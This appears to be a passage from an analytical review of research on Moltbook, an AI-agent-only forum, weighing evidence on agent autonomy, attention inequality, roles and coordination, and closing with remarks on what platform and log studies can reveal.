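Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that prompts them at intervals to read and post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos and begun to invent a private language. Such posts are weak evidence of organisation, because an agent can announce a government even if no other agent obeys it.

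Many of the posts on Moltbook may have originated with people rather than agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Li estimated how many agents acted on their own by measuring how regularly they posted. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggests an automatic schedule, and one above 1 suggests that a person was prompting the agent. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent human-influenced. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

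Li used a shutdown of the site to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. In the first six hours, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing.

Even so, the percentages are uncertain. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) also counted scores above 1 as a sign of human influence, but only 20.1 per cent of its sample scored that high. Combining timing signs in a stricter test gave 8.8 per cent. Timing is also indirect evidence, since an agent can post a person's words on schedule, or post irregularly because its computer was switched off.

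An agent that nobody prompts is still partly designed by a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that always welcomes newcomers may therefore have found that role on the site, or it may just be following its file.

### Attention, roles and shared work

Activity on Moltbook was extremely unequal. The most active 1 per cent of authors wrote 47.7 per cent of the content, compared with 13.5 per cent on Reddit, according to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026). Ten communities held 85.1 per cent of all posts in the data analysed in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026).

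People could create much of this inequality without any organisation among agents. Li found that four accounts, apparently run together, wrote 32 per cent of all comments. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent.

Attention is a better sign of influence than output, because attention depends on what other agents do. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that attention was also concentrated, with the top 10 per cent of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), accounts that joined early received more attention in total, though they also had more time to gather it. Only about 1 per cent of commenting relationships ran both ways, so most agents with an audience posted to it without commenting in return.

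This attention did not turn into lasting leadership. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no durable authority on the site, although a few agents wrote a large share of the comments. Turnover was also high, and Li reports that about three-quarters of the agents that first looked autonomous later disappeared from his data.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for roles among 90,704 agents over three weeks. They placed 93.5 per cent in a barely active outer group and gave the rest labels such as "connector" based on their network position. These groupings reflect activity and position at one time, so they are not evidence of lasting roles.

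Yee and Koh also searched 60,045 technical discussions for joint work. They required at least three agents, five comments, a technical keyword and a duration of 30 minutes. Only 164 discussions (about 0.3 per cent) qualified, and 11 of those (6.7 per cent) reached the score that Yee and Koh counted as success. Comparable single-agent threads scored much better on average.

This is weak evidence that working together made agents worse, because harder problems may attract more participants, as Yee and Koh acknowledge. Their score is also a poor measure of success. It gave up to 0.3 points for the quality of the comments and up to 0.7 for code, tests and valid syntax, and success required 0.5. A discussion that solved a problem in plain words would have failed, while one with tidy but useless code could have passed. The finding that agents rarely worked together is more convincing than the comparison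 of quality. Moltbook gave them no common task, so they had little reason to work together.

### What each record can reveal

If one agent in a group does most of the merging for a week, a platform study could show that the agent is unusually busy and whether similar agents appear in thousands of other groups. It usually couldn't show whether an owner had told the agent to do this. A log study like METR's, which had the agents' messages and reasoning, could show who asked the agent for help and what reasons the agents gave. Finding out whether the group needed that agent would require removing it and running the group again, which is easiest for the developer.

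Cursor could combine these strengths by publishing the logs of its failed flat teams. Lin says its system logged every message, action and command output with a timestamp so that developers could replay a session. Outsiders could use the logs to check whether any agent had begun to coordinate the others before the developers assigned the roles. Cursor could also rerun the flat design with a newer model and a separate claim for each task, to see whether agents still need planners imposed on them.
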